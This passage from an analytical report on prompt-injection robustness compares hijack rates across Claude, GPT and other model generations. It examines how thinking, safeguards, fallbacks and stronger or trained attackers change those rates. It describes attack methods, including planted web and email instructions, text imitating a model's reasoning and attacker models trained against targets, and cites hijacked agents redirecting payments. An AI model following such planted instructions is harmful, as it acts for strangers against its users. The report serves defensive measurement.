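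Sonnet 5 had the lowest hijack rate of all, at 0.93% of attempts, compared with 3.70% for Opus 5. The difference between the two is less certain than those rates suggest, because attackers succeeded in nearly as many environments against Sonnet 5 (9) as against Opus 5 (11). The attacks that worked on Opus 5 worked more often when repeated. Ten attempts in the same environment are not independent tests, so the number of environments is the safer basis for comparison.

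Lack of skill probably doesn't explain Sonnet 5's low hijack rate. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, completed half of the browser attacks, so those attacks can't have required more skill than Sonnet 5 had.

The same reasoning helps to explain what happened in the Mythos line, where the browser rate rose from 5.9% for Mythos Preview to 29.7% for Mythos 5. Since *f*, the chance of following, can't be more than 100%, Sonnet 4.6 must have had a *c*, or chance of completion, of at least 50.7%. Suppose that Mythos Preview, a stronger model, was at least as able to finish an attack it had begun. Then

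*f* for Mythos Preview ≤ 5.9% ÷ 50.7% ≈ 12%

*f* for Mythos 5 ≥ 29.7%

On that assumption, Mythos 5 followed injections at least two and a half times as often as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview may also have started some attacks and then deliberately stopped, which would make its *c* lower than its skill alone would, but the newer model would still have resisted less. Greater skill at the attacker's task is therefore unlikely to explain the rise.

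Mythos 5 also did worse than Mythos Preview in coding and computer use, though both models had very low rates there. In the coding test, none of the 8,000 attacks worked on Mythos Preview, while 0.45% worked on Mythos 5, and Anthropic said it was investigating. Mythos 5 did better only on an older Gray Swan benchmark, where the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded fell from 6.1% to 4.8%.

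### Different settings, different rankings

Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 were almost equally easy to hijack in a browser, but attacks in coding succeeded about 16 times as often on Opus 4.8. In June, Anthropic called the Mythos models its most resilient against prompt injection. The coding and computer-use results support that claim much better than the browser results do.

Sonnet 5's ranking also depends on the setting. In computer use, its hijack rate was 2.25%, higher than Mythos 5's or Opus 5's, and on the external benchmark it had the highest rate of the four models. So the results don't show that a smaller model is generally safer. But the computer-use test is small, and all of the successful attacks on Opus 5, about 15 out of 2,800 attempts, came from one scenario.

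Safeguards can hide differences between models. With probes on, the hijack rates in the coding test were 0.41% for Mythos 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, a fivefold difference, compared with sixteenfold without them. In the browser test, the newest safeguards brought nearly every model's rate close to zero, so it is hard to tell from those rates which model is more robust.

Safeguards can also work much better for one model than for another. The browser figures in the table are for safeguards that Anthropic developed in response to Mythos 5's poor results. With the earlier safeguards, attacks in this test succeeded 0.5% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 6.5% of the time on Mythos 5, a rate 13 times as high, even though the two models were about equally vulnerable without protection.

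### When an older model answers instead

In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, its most capable public model at the time, and changed how it tested for prompt injection. Fable's safeguards against misuse include classifiers that look for risky cybersecurity or biology content. When a classifier is triggered, an older model can answer in Fable's place (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity content). Anthropic calls this a fallback. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes fallbacks in its injection rates for the first time, because users encounter them too.

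The September card also has a new browser test with 110 environments, a larger version of the external benchmark, and a second coding test with a stronger version of Shade. These rates were measured without the probes and the tool-call classifier.

| Model | Coding, earlier attacker | Coding, stronger attacker | Computer use | Browser, new set | External benchmark, larger set, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
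| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 2.50% | 6.04% | 6.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 2.25% | 0.28% | – |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 0.18% | 2.09% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 0.07% | 2.64% | 1.0% |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, yet the coding rate was 0.45% for Mythos 5 in June and 9.70% for Fable 5 in September. The fallback explains nearly all of the increase. In the September test, Opus 4.8 gave 99% of the valid responses meant to come from Fable 5 and 95% of those meant to come from Fable 5.1, so the two rates above 9% mostly measure Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests, and none of those attacks succeeded.

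In the new browser test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came through fallbacks, 20 of them through Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of attempts, or about 120, and roughly one in six of those succeeded. When Fable 5.1 handled the whole session, under 1% of attempts succeeded.

These figures suggest that Fable 5.1 was much harder to hijack than its published coding rate implies. But the comparison isn't like-for-like, because classifiers determined which model answered each request. Fable 5.1 answered the requests that looked less like cyberattacks, and the injections in them may have been less effective.

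As an unwanted side effect, a protection against misuse by users sent some of the attacked sessions to an older model that was easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how the different classifiers interact. The fallback did not make attacks more successful on the external benchmark, where they succeeded against Fable 5.1 about 0.06% of the time through the fallback and 0.07% directly.

These comparisons don't include the next generation, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, because it only came out in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). ANGLER did include a newer Claude model, Sonnet 5.5, which engaged with planted web content far less often than Sonnet 4.5 did.

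### Why rates from different cards can't form one series

Anthropic introduced its browser test along with Opus 4.5 and has replaced the environments and attacks several times since, because newer models did too well on the old ones. This keeps the test useful for comparing the latest models, but results from different versions can't be compared to track change from one generation to the next. Attackers hijacked Mythos Preview, for example, in 1 of 148 environments on one version of the test and in 19 of 129 on the next, although the model had not changed.

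On the earlier set of 148, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 80% of environments without safeguards. The comparable figure for Opus 4.8 is 63%, though it comes from a different set of attacks. The 31.5% for Opus 4.8 can't be compared with the 80% because it is a share of attempts, not environments.

The external benchmark also changed. Opus 5's rate rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan added scenarios and attacks and began allowing fallbacks.

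Even on a fixed test, the hijack rate may fall partly because the attacks are out of date. The attackers in the coding test learned on earlier models, and the attacks in the September browser test were also first developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. Newer models may still be vulnerable to attacks developed against them.

The stronger version of Shade shows how much this matters. It had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded 90.93% of the time on Opus 5, compared with 2.68% for the earlier version in the same card. Some of those successes came through fallbacks to Opus 4.8. In the earlier coding test, 57% of Opus 5's responses did. If the share was the same with the stronger attacker, and every attack that reached Opus 4.8 worked, then the attacks on Opus 5 itself must still have succeeded

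(90.9 − 57) ÷ 43 ≈ 79%

of the time. The stronger attacker's rate against Opus 4.8 can be estimated from the test of Fable 5.1. All of the successful attacks in that test came through the fallback, which handled about 64% of requests, so the rate on Opus 4.8 was roughly 57 ÷ 64, or 89%. In July, Opus 5 had looked more than ten times as robust as Opus 4.8 in coding. Against the stronger attacker, most or all of that advantage disappeared.

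The exception is Fable 5.1, which answered 2,826 of the stronger attacker's requests itself, with no successful attacks. Some attacks did succeed against Opus 5 and Fable 5 themselves. It is still a problem that the classifiers affected which requests the model answered, but this result is the best sign in the cards of an improvement that lasts against a stronger attacker.

Anthropic also chooses which tests to publish. It dropped one external benchmark on which Claude models had near-perfect scores and replaced it with another on which they also lead. Gray Swan, rather than Anthropic, ran the coding, computer-use and external tests, and Anthropic published several results that reflect badly on its models. But the browser test, which has the largest differences between generations, is Anthropic's own.

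### OpenAI, Google and Meta

The external benchmark also gives figures for other developers' models. In July, Anthropic published these results for the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts:

| Developer | Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 16.5% |

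For OpenAI's models, the hijack rate barely changed from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, was also the hardest of that generation to hijack. In INFUSE, resistance to hijacking appeared to improve more in the earlier step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

One Meta model can't show a trend between generations, and there is no good pair of Google models to compare either. Anthropic's July results include Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Anthropic says its rate is not directly comparable because participants in the contest that supplied the attacks had targeted that model. On the larger benchmark in September, Anthropic reported 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the lowest rate among other companies' models. The clearest comparison between Google's generations is still the rerun of Arena attacks, in which Gemini 3 Pro did far better than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

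Gray Swan tested these models through the companies' public services, which may have included extra safeguards. A difference between two companies could therefore come partly from protections outside the model. None of these comparisons includes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4, so they can't show whether either company's newest models have improved. They also don't include separate rates for coding, computer use and browsing for companies other than Anthropic.

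### Capability or training?

Each new generation in these comparisons was more capable than the last, but the hijack rate did not always move in the same direction.

| Step to a more capable model | Change in hijack rate without safeguards |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | Fell in all three settings and on the external benchmark in July |
| Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 | Rose in all three settings, fell on an older external benchmark |
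| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | Fell on every test in September, but fallbacks distort the rates |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Hardly changed on the external benchmark |

If capability largely determined how easy a model was to hijack, these steps should have looked more alike. Something else that changed between generations must matter at least as much, and training against injection is the obvious candidate. Anthropic calls preventing prompt injection one of its highest priorities, but its published injection results don't include how much of this training each model received, so outsiders can't separate the effect of the training from that of capability.

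The rise in the hijack rate from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 is the part of the series that best fits the worry that more capable models are easier to hijack. If Mythos 5 had at least as much training against injection as Mythos Preview, then something else raised the rate. The cause could be greater capability, training for another purpose that happened to weaken the model's resistance, or a set of browser attacks that happened to work well on it. Comparing only these two models can't show which explanation is right.

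The fall from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is a firmer result, but a limited one. Opus 5's browser hijack rate was about one-eighth of Opus 4.8's, even though Opus 5 was more capable and so probably at least as able to finish an attack. This suggests that its resistance to those attacks improved by at least a factor of eight. A developer can evidently make a model much more capable and much harder to hijack with a given set of attacks in the same generation. In coding, however, the stronger version of Shade found other attacks that still worked on Opus 5 most of the time.

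## Does more reasoning make an agent harder to hijack?

Comparisons between models mix the effects of capability and training. Testing the same model at different reasoning effort settings largely avoids this problem. More reasoning has made some agents much harder to hijack and others much easier. For Claude Opus 4.8, it reduced hijacking in a coding test but increased it in a browser test.

A reasoning model writes intermediate text, often called its thinking, before it calls a tool or gives an answer. Developers can turn thinking off or adjust its amount in many models. More thinking usually improves performance on hard tasks, so it makes the same model a more capable agent. Comparing a model with thinking on and off is still imperfect, because training may have prepared it better for one mode than the other.

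In the inbox example, an agent could use its thinking to check whether the user had asked it to send the contract to anyone. That would raise *d*, the chance of detecting a reason to refuse. But it could also work out how to carry out the stranger's request, or come up with a reason the user might want it. So more thinking might also raise *c*, the chance of completion, although in ArmedAgent higher effort did not lead GPT-6 Astra to carry out more injections.

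### OpenAI's early results

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two of the company's first reasoning models. They had not trained either model against the attacks in the study.

In the test closest to hijacking, a model received a factual question and a web page that contained the answer. The attacker had added instructions to the page telling the model to output a certain word instead. More injections on the page made the attack stronger, but with enough reasoning the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings. Outputting one word takes no skill, so this is evidence about *f*, the chance that the model follows the injected instructions.

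More reasoning did not help in every test. When a content rule was ambiguous, attackers could often find a request that did not clearly break it, and extra reasoning made little difference. In one arithmetic test, the attacker tried to make the model give the correct answer multiplied by seven. At first, the attack succeeded more often as reasoning increased, probably because a model that reasoned very little couldn't work out what the attacker wanted. With still more reasoning, the success rate fell toward zero.

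Attackers can also target a model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini think less, which made it easier to attack, though o1-preview resisted much better. They also suggested that an attacker might lure a model into long, useless reasoning, which they called "nerd sniping".

Zaremba and colleagues wrote that a safe model must be able to separate instructions from data, have rules to follow, know those rules and apply them to unfamiliar cases. Their study had a narrower aim than solving prompt injection, and its results concern only the last of these abilities. Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, pointed out that prompt injection is so hard to solve because instructions and data are mixed together.

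### Tool calls in the middle of thinking

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests on 12 open reasoning models. The researchers limited the models' thinking to set lengths, from 100 to 16,000 tokens, and prompted any model that stopped early to continue. QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of planted instructions at the highest limit, up from about 35% at the lowest. The prompt included an explicit rule against following instructions in the data, and the researchers think longer reasoning helped mainly by giving the models room to recall and apply it.

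The result was different when the models could call tools while thinking. Phi-4-reasoning made no unsafe calls when allowed 100 tokens, but made them in about 13% of cases when allowed 8,000. Wu and colleagues argue that every extra step is another chance for something to go wrong, much as every extra document is for an agent on a long task. If each step has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful action, the chance of at least one is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000.

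This argument assumes that the risk never disappears, but an agent that realizes at step 50 that a stranger wrote the instruction may be safe from then on. The argument also applies only if a single bad step does harm, as a tool call can. An agent that considers an attacker's request in its thinking and then rejects it has done no harm.

The experiment is only a rough test. The models couldn't call tools while thinking, so the researchers simulated that ability with a special prompt. A model limited to 100 tokens may also have had too little room to write a tool call, in which case it sometimes seemed safe only because it couldn't complete the call.

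### Agents with thinking on and off

Gray Swan's two contests give limited evidence about agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that in the first contest, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust, and longer reasoning hardly helped o3-mini. The organizers considered this evidence inconclusive. The results also combine hijackings with attacks by the agent's own user.

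After the second contest (the Arena), Dziemian and colleagues reran selected attacks on two versions of Kimi K2. The attacks worked 35% of the time on the version without thinking and 30% on the version with it. This difference may understate the benefit of thinking, because participants had attacked only the thinking version, and some of the attacks were selected because they had worked on it. However, Moonshot released the thinking version as a separate model, so the improvement could also come from its training.

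The organizers turned thinking off for most models in the Arena, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, but not for Claude Haiku 4.5, so the lower hijack rates of the two larger Claude models can't be compared directly with Haiku's. The most successful kind of attack in the contest was planted text that imitated a model's own reasoning, which worked in 4.3% of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues don't know whether it would work as well on models with thinking turned on.

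Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, made a more controlled comparison. They ran AgentDojo cases until the agent first read the injection, then saved the state of the conversation. Each model then continued from the same saved states several times, with and without thinking. They counted a run as complying if the agent made a tool call that changed something and contained one of the attacker's details, such as an account number.

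| Model | Workplaces tested | Complied without thinking | Complied with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | All four | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B | Bank | 94% | 69% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Bank and Slack | 13% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Bank and Slack | 62% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Bank | 6% | 51% |

Thinking made the Qwen models harder to hijack, but it made Gemini and Nemotron easier to hijack. The measure counts a transfer to the attacker's account even if the agent gets the subject line wrong, so it is closer to *f* than AgentDojo's own score is. It still requires a working tool call, and thinking may have made a small model like Nemotron better at producing one. All the models also continued conversations that Qwen3-8B had begun, and they might not have reached the same point by themselves.

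Anthropic published a similar comparison for larger models in its July card for Opus 5. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded without thinking, then the share that succeeded with it. Both were measured without safeguards.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 17.44% / 7.03% | 6.21% / 7.14% | 17.8% / 31.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.29% / 0.31% | 6.04% / 2.25% | 1.01% / 0.93% |
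| Opus 5 | 0.41% / 0.56% | 0.39% / 0.54% | 4.30% / 3.70% |

Thinking cut the success rate of coding attacks on Opus 4.8 by more than half, but nearly doubled the rate in the browser test. The number of scenarios with at least one successful attack also fell in coding, from 38 to 23 out of 40, and rose in the browser, from 60 to 81 out of 129. Neither change is likely to be due to chance.

Thinking made little difference for Opus 5 on any test. For Sonnet 5, the only sizable change was in computer use, where attacks succeeded in 7 scenarios without thinking and 4 with it, but that test has only 14 scenarios.

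### How the decision forms

Jia and colleagues also examined when an agent decides whether to comply. They estimated *p*(*s*), the chance that it complies when it continues from a saved state *s*, and compared these chances across states:

*V* = variance of *p*(*s*) ÷ [*y*(1 − *y*)]

where *y* is the overall share of runs that comply. *V* is the share of the variation in outcomes that is already fixed when the agent reads the injection. Suppose that an agent complies in half of all runs. If it always complies from half of the states and never from the others, *V* is 1. If it has a 50% chance of complying from every state, *V* is 0.

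For Qwen3-8B, *V* was 0.91 without thinking and 0.62 with it, so thinking left more of the decision open after the agent had read the injection. To see when the rest was settled, the team cut off the model's thinking partway through and had it continue from that point several times. In the bank cases where the outcome was still open, the first 30% of the thinking settled about 36% of the remaining variation, and the first 70% settled about 62%. The thinking therefore affected what the model did next, rather than just explaining a choice it had already made.

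Noticing an injection was not enough to make the model resist. In these open cases, most of the runs that complied discussed the injection early in the thinking, but only about half of the runs that resisted did. In one run, the model treated the attacker's instruction as a note from the user, wavered between the two tasks and then redirected a payment to the attacker. In another, the model had not mentioned the password that the attacker wanted changed by halfway through its thinking, but it went on to change it. It did the same in all four continuations from that point.

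Thinking also makes outcomes less repeatable, so small differences are harder to measure. Without thinking, two runs from the same state agreed 90% to 99% of the time for most models, depending on the model and workplace. With thinking, the range was 65% to 94%. In the travel cases, thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's compliance by an average of 4.6 percentage points, but a comparison with only one run per case would have shown an increase 14% of the time.

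### Model, setting or attack?

The effect of thinking depends on the model. With the same attack and the same 117 saved states in the bank, thinking lowered compliance from 60% to 38% for Qwen3-8B but raised it from 44% to 66% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Thinking helped Qwen3-8B resist each kind of attack, but by different amounts. Compliance fell by 22 percentage points when the planted text posed as a message from the user, and by 7 points for each of two other attacks. Jia and colleagues suggest that the model had more to weigh when both requests seemed to come from the user, while an open command to ignore its earlier instructions leaves less to think about. They did not test this explanation directly.

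The effect of the setting is harder to judge. Opus 4.8 had opposite results in coding and in a browser, but the attackers differed too. Gray Swan's software produced the coding attacks, while professional testers wrote the browser attacks. Either set of attacks may also have suited one mode better than the other.

Differences in training may explain why thinking helps some models and harms others. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, proposed that extra computation helps most when training has already made a model fairly robust. They tested models that answer questions about images, using pictures that an attacker had altered to force a certain answer. Adding an instruction to ignore text in the image made the most robust of three related models much harder to attack, but did not help the least robust one. In a separate test, a reasoning model gained little from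 longer thinking until the researchers hardened the part that processes images.

The agent results don't follow this pattern neatly. In coding, Opus 4.8 was much less robust than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, yet it was the only one that thinking clearly helped. The newer models were hijacked so rarely that they had little room to improve. Without thinking, Nemotron complied least often of the models Jia and colleagues compared, but thinking harmed it most. Image attacks are also very different from instructions in an email, so McDonald and colleagues' hypothesis may not apply to agents.

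More of the evidence fits a narrower explanation, which is that thinking helps when training or the prompt leads the model to use it to check whose instruction it is reading. Wu and colleagues gave their models an explicit rule to apply, and longer thinking helped. But a model that hasn't been trained or prompted to make this check may spend the extra thinking on the attacker's task. Testing this would require models that differ only in how their developers trained them to reason about outside text.

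### Shops that steer the agent

More reasoning has helped more consistently against a related threat, in which a website steers an agent toward a bad choice without giving it any instructions. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated online marketplaces and asked agents to buy the product that best met a user's stated requirements. In one version, the shops used common sales tactics, such as sponsored listings, fees that appeared late and claims that stock was running low. A neutral version offered the same products at the same prices without these tactics.

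Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in neutral shops and 17.3% of the time in shops that pursued their own interests. These figures are not hijack rates, because no outsider had planted a command.

On 20 tasks in one of the steering shops, the share of best purchases generally rose with reasoning effort, size and model generation.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Best product bought |
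|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Low | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Low | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Medium | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Low | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Low | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Low | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 90.0% |

Sol at low effort bought the best product every time in the neutral version of this shop, so its 51.7% was due to the steering, not an inability to do the task. Larger models did better within the GPT-5.6 generation, but all three sizes of GPT-5 scored zero. For GPT-5.5, more reasoning stopped helping beyond medium effort.

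Reasoning probably helps an agent more reliably with choosing products than with resisting injections, because the user has said what to look for and the agent can check each product against that. An injection adds a competing request, and the agent can use its extra reasoning on that request instead.

Even at high reasoning effort, Sol failed when the shop had 2,112 products. It bought the best product 90% of the time in the neutral version, but never in 50 attempts with steering, when it always stopped at the first of 88 pages of results. Li and colleagues then used a harness that made the agent write down the user's goal before browsing and check its choice before buying, which raised Sol's score from zero to 80%.

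## How much do the rates depend on the attacker's strength and persistence?

Changing how much a model reasons can halve or double its hijack rate, but changing the attacker can have a much larger effect. In one US government test, new attacks raised the success rate against the same model from 11% to 81%. Some differences between model generations shrink or disappear when the attacker is stronger or can try repeatedly.

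### Why a model can resist old attacks and fail against new ones

People usually publish a static attack because it worked on the models of the time, and developers can then train new models to resist it. This training may raise the detection rate *d* in the formula *f* = *u* × (1 − *d* × *w*) only for attacks that resemble the published ones. Suppose *u* and *w* are both 95%. If the model detects 95% of familiar attacks and 20% of new ones, it follows 9% of the familiar attacks and 77% of the new ones.

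CAISI found a gap of about this size in tests it published in January 2025. It tested the October 2024 upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, where the model resisted existing attacks much better than the previous version. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for the upgraded model. They developed these on a random sample of the office suite's user tasks and tested them on the rest, so the attacks could not succeed just by fitting the tasks they were written for. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time.

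The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three workplaces, which suggests that an attacker may not need to know much about the setting. CAISI published no results for the older version against the new attacks, so the upgrade may have brought a real improvement. But the 11% rate was a poor guide to how often a determined attacker could succeed.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defenses, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues used software that tries many attack texts and revises them based on the model's responses. Against most of the defenses, these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

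One of these defenses was Meta SecAlign, Meta's model trained to resist prompt injection. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, and the adaptive search 96%. The same kind of training had cut hijacking sharply in INFUSE, but only against fixed attacks, so it may do little against a determined attacker.

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defenses, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. The attackers had plenty of computing power and sometimes useful feedback, such as a detector's confidence score. The study shows that attackers can break these defenses, but it doesn't measure how much effort an ordinary criminal would need.

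### What happens when the attacker tries again

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Several published results give rates for both one attempt and many, so they can be used to test the formula. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, and the external benchmark figures come from Anthropic's card for Opus 5. Anthropic's models were tested without added safeguards, but GPT-5.6 Sol may have had some, because that test used OpenAI's public service.

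| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, external benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, external benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, external benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five attacker goals (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | over 99.9% | 80% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

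The formula overestimates the success rate in every case. For Opus 5 the error could be small, because the published 0.2% is rounded and could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, which gives predictions from 2.2% to 3.7%. Rounding can't explain the error for Opus 4.6. At 17.8% per attempt, an attacker should have a 99% chance of success after only 24 attempts, yet all 200 attempts failed in about a fifth of the scenarios.

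The likely reason is that scenarios differ. Suppose that a test has two scenarios, and each attempt succeeds 40% of the time in one and never in the other. The average is 20%, so the formula predicts an 89% chance of success within ten attempts. In fact, the attacker will almost certainly succeed in one scenario and never in the other, so the rate is about 50%. In general, if *pᵢ* is the rate in scenario *i* and *p̄* is the average rate, then

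average of [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ] ≤ 1 − (1 − *p̄*)ᵏ

For more than one attempt, the two sides are equal only if every scenario has the same rate.

Opus 4.6's 78.6% means that attacks succeeded at least once in 11 of the 14 scenarios in the computer-use test. In each of the other three, all 200 attempts failed. If those three scenarios were completely safe, the average success rate in the other 11 was about 23% per attempt. But 200 failures are also compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.5% per attempt, and at that rate an attacker with thousands of attempts would probably get through.

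Attempts can also depend on one another, because an adaptive attacker learns from failures. This raises the reported rate, possibly above the formula's prediction. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) tested this effect at OpenAI by having one language model write attacks to make another break its developer's instructions. With the same number of attempts, the attacker succeeded more often when it could see the results of earlier tries than when it started fresh each time, and the gap grew with the number of attempts. These were direct attacks, but an attacker who plants text on a web page could learn in the same way.

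How much persistence matters depends on the attacker's target. Someone who wants one company's files needs only one success and may try hundreds of times, so the relevant rate is the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. However, each failure gives the company a chance to notice the attack. Someone who plants a single text on a popular page cares more about the success rate for one attempt. If 100,000 agents read the page and the text hijacks 0.2% of them, the attacker gets 200 victims from that one text.

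### Attackers that train on their targets

An attacker can also train a model to write injections, by rewarding it whenever one succeeds. This works badly against a very robust target, because the attacking model has no successes to learn from. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, describe the problem for a method that generates *K* injections for each case and compares their results. The model learns only if some succeed and others fail. If each injection has a chance *s* of success, the probability of this is

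1 − (1 − *s*)ᴷ − *s*ᴷ

With ten injections and an *s* of 0.01%, only about one group in a thousand teaches the model anything.

Yin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, to attack OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra on the AgentDyn benchmark. Attackers trained with two existing methods never succeeded against either target. The team then trained an attacker on GPT-5 nano first, then Luna, then Terra, moving from easier targets to harder ones. Within ten attempts, this attacker succeeded in 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra.

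The attacker's success depended heavily on which models it practiced on. When it started with GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded against Luna 1.4% of the time, compared with 87.5% at the same stage when it started with GPT-5 nano. When it skipped Luna, it succeeded against Terra 1.6% of the time. So a success rate of zero for a trained attacker may only mean that the attacker never began to learn. The same caution may apply to Opus 4.6's coding result, because Anthropic reported that Shade, Gray Swan's attacking software, never succeeded against it.

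Scenarios differed here too. A single attempt against Terra succeeded 18.3% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts an 87% chance of success within ten attempts, nearly twice the actual rate.

The attacker also worked on models it had never trained on. It succeeded in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6 Luna and 35.5% against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, again within ten attempts. Further training against Muse Spark 1.2 raised its success rate on that model to 82.3%. A test that reuses an attacker trained on other models can therefore find less than half the success rate that an attacker trained against the new model would reach.

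OpenAI trained a much larger attacker, GPT-Red, alongside a varied group of defending models that were rewarded for resisting its attacks and finishing their own tasks. Wallace and colleagues tested it on scenarios from Gray Swan's Arena contest, where it found more working attacks than the human contestants had. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack, and did better when it could test attacks on the target. Less than a year earlier, automated attackers had trailed people in Nasr and colleagues' contest.

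GPT-Red found working attacks against every GPT-5 model through GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to train GPT-5.6, which the company called its most robust model against prompt injection. But on the external benchmark in Anthropic's card, the hijack rate hardly changed from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Yin and colleagues' much smaller attacker also successfully attacked Luna and Terra two months after OpenAI described the training. Training against one strong attacker evidently did not protect the whole GPT-5.6 generation from other attackers.

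### When attackers and targets both improve

Better models help defenders as well as attackers, and two studies have tried to measure the balance. Neither tested hijacked agents.

In 2024, Howe, Zajac and colleagues tested how a defending model's size affects its robustness in *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*. They used the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters but had the same training data and procedure, so they differed mainly in size. Each model had to classify text, for example as spam or not. The attacker added ten tokens to the text to make the model give the wrong answer.

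Without any defense, larger models were slightly harder to attack, but random differences in training mattered at least as much as making a model ten times larger. The researchers then repeatedly attacked models of up to about 900 million parameters and added the successful attacks to the models' training data. The larger models learned to resist faster and ended up more robust.

Training against one attack also protected larger models better against a stronger one. Howe and colleagues trained models against random tokens, then attacked them with a method that searches for the most damaging tokens. For models with more than 100 million parameters, the attack's success rate fell below 25% after four rounds of training. For smaller models, it was still near 70% or higher after ten rounds. This fits the small SecAlign comparison in INFUSE, where the same kind of training helped the larger Llama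 model more. But a small model with this training was more robust than a large model without it.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, varied the attacker as well. They removed the safety training from 22 models and used these to write jailbreaks for 29 targets, in more than 600 combinations. They measured the capability of both sides with MMLU-Pro. If the attacker's score is *a* and the target's is *t*, the capability gap is

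δ = ln[*a*/(1 − *a*)] − ln[*t*/(1 − *t*)]

For a typical target, the success rate *S* followed

ln[*S*/(1 − *S*)] = 1.73δ − 0.79

where *S* counts a request as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked. The formula gives these rates for some example scores:

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 40% | 68% |
| 62% | 62% | 31% |
| 62% | 80% | 9% |
| 80% | 80% | 31% |

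A better target lowers the rate if the attacker stays the same. But if the attacker moves to a better model, the target becomes easier to break again. To bring the rate back to 9% against an attacker that scores 80%, the target would need a score of about 91%. On this account, defenders gain only if their models improve faster than the ones attackers can use. Panfilov and colleagues also cite later work by Howe's team, which found that attackers' use of extra computation outpaces defenders'.

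The formula may not apply to hijacking. A jailbreak asks for something openly harmful, so a more capable model may be better at seeing why it should refuse. But an injection can ask for an ordinary action, such as sending a file, that is wrong only because a stranger asked for it. Even for jailbreaks, general capability is not the only factor. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their scores predicted, probably because of their safety training.

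Panfilov and colleagues warned that special training could make a weak model a much stronger attacker than one would expect from its score. Yin and colleagues showed that this can happen with prompt injection, where their 4-billion-parameter attacker broke far more capable models. An attacker does not need to match the target's general ability if it gets enough training on the right models.

### Two current models under the same attacks

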